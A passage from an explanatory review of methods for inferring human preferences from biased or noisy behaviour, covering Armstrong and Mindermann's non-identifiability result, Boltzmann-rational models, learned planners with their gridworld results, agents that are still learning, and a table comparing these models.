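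The absurd pairs are less convincing. The shortest program for a person's policy might itself compute that policy from aims and biases, in which case an absurd pair would only relabel the program's output. An analyst who could read the program might still find the aims in it, but would need a criterion for recognising them (own argument).

The result about regret describes the worst case. If a car chooses between two roads whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, it can lose at most 2, or at most 1 on average if it tosses a coin (own calculation). An analyst who knows that few people enjoy traffic jams can expect to do much better, but that knowledge is the kind of assumption about rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

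The most practical reply is to restrict the planner. In the Boltzmann rule, the mirror image replaces β with −β and r with −r, so requiring β to be positive rules it out. If the person really does follow the rule, the size of β then affects only the scale of the inferred rewards (own derivation). A fairly weak normative assumption can therefore remove much of the ambiguity when the rest of the model is right, but the data cannot confirm that it is right.

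*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives a more encouraging result for choices between two options under uncertainty. It finds that an analyst can identify exact preferences even from people who decide suboptimally, and that more uncertain cases make this easier. For example, if a doctor treats patients whenever the risk of disease is above 20%, she regards a missed disease as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An analyst could not learn this trade-off from cases where the diagnosis is certain.

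This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it still depends on limits on the person's possible errors. If the doctor underestimates every risk by half, the same behaviour means she considers a missed disease nine times as bad (own calculation).

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether apparent biases could be good uses of limited computation, which would give the analyst an independent reason to expect particular planners. They think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution. They prefer to start from the fact that people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The human judges in the doughnut experiments supplied assumptions of this kind, though they agreed more about explanations such as temptation than about what the diner preferred.

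### Learning the planner with added assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested how much an analyst has to assume. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning a policy. They then adjusted the rewards until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because a planner that minimizes the negated reward also plans in the same way everywhere and produces the same behavior. They therefore also assumed either that the analyst knows the rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

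To use the assumption of near-optimality, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it together with the rewards. They tested this on random 14×14 gridworlds with simulated demonstrators who were optimal, myopic, overconfident, underconfident, or Naive or Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows the fraction of the maximum reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over the demonstrators.

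| Planner | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network trained jointly with the rewards, from an optimal start | 86.4% |
| Network trained jointly with the rewards, from a random start | 2.6% |
| Exact soft-optimal planner, no learning | 71.9% |

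The 2.6% result shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in practice. Without some assumption about competence, the network and the rewards together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were nearly useless.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the inaccuracy of a neural planner "dwarfs" the benefit. This conclusion is too pessimistic given their data, because they base it on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner earned 98.1% and the networks about 87%. The exact planner also earned 96–97% for noiseless Naive and Sophisticated demonstrators, but it averaged only about 64% for the other nine (own calculation), so the learned planners did better across the whole range of demonstrators. Noise in the demonstrators' choices may account for much of the difference.

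The larger obstacle is the amount of data. Each of Shah and colleagues' 2019 experiments used 8,000 complete policies, and the method with known rewards needed those rewards for 7,000 of them. No single person could provide that many, and people may plan differently when cooking than when driving. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of one planner for all tasks very strong. The supervised method that Schwarzer's team proposed in 2025 doesn't build a planner, but it still needs known rewards.

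The scores don't measure the reward scale, because the scale doesn't affect a robot that plans optimally. If the analyst learns the planner without known rewards, the network can compensate for a change in the units of reward. If some rewards are known, they set the units, as in Ghosal's calibration tasks, as long as the person responds to her own rewards as she did to the known ones (own derivation).

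### People who are still learning

A commuter who has just moved to the city makes mistakes because she doesn't yet know the roads. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an analyst who watches her learn. It assumes either that her average loss per decision shrinks towards zero or that she follows the Boltzmann rule with estimated rewards that approach the true ones.

Under the first assumption, the analyst can do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's last choice is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the analyst's total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on the learner's. But a commuter who takes the river road from the first day has zero loss whether she loves it or finds all the roads equally good, so the analyst can't tell how strong her preferences are.

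The second assumption lets the analyst estimate the whole reward function. The method treats a person's recorded choices as if she had known her rewards all along. For two roads, the estimated difference in reward is the log-odds of her choices so far, divided by β. Her early mistakes distort this estimate, but the distortion shrinks as she makes more choices.

For example, suppose the river road is better by 1 and β = 1, but on day t the commuter believes the gap is 1 − 1/√t. Apart from sampling error, the analyst infers a gap of 0.81 after 100 days and 0.98 after 10,000. Discarding the first 50 days raises the 100-day estimate to 0.88 but halves the data (own calculation).

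The method requires a known β, and a wrong value rescales the reward estimate here too, no matter how long the record of choices is (own derivation). The guarantee also weakens when the person rarely chooses some options, because it depends on the probability of the least likely one. The paper proves its results but does not test them on people.

The model also excludes persistent errors. The theorem requires the commuter's estimates to converge to the truth, but the commuter who misjudged the motorway in her first week never corrects her estimate.

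### Comparing the models

No model in the table can determine the absolute scale of a person's rewards from their choices unless the model's formula or an outside source supplies the units. "Varying noise" means noise whose size depends on the situation.

| Model | Persistent error | Directional bias | Varying noise | Cost in data and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rule with one β | No | No | No | Least data; errors must be independent |
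| BPD | Yes | Not if most people share it | Partly | Many people or states; a base distribution; heavy simulation |
| β for each state (Lerner) | Partly, as neglect of some rewards | Partly, as neglect of some rewards | Yes | Several people with the same rewards; a restricted form for β(s) |
| β for each comparison (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*) | No | If the judge recognises it and some labels are right | Yes | A reliable judge; some annotated examples |
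| Named biases (Evans and colleagues) | Yes, such as false beliefs | Yes, if on the list | No | Few choices; a correct list of biases; bounded priors |
| Planning budgets (Jacob and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, towards options that are easy to find | Partly, through different budgets | The right search procedure; data grouped by person or situation |
| Learned planner (Shah and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | In principle | Thousands of policies; near-optimality or known rewards |
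| Learning agent (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*) | Only if it fades | Only if it fades | No | A long record; a known β; every option tried |
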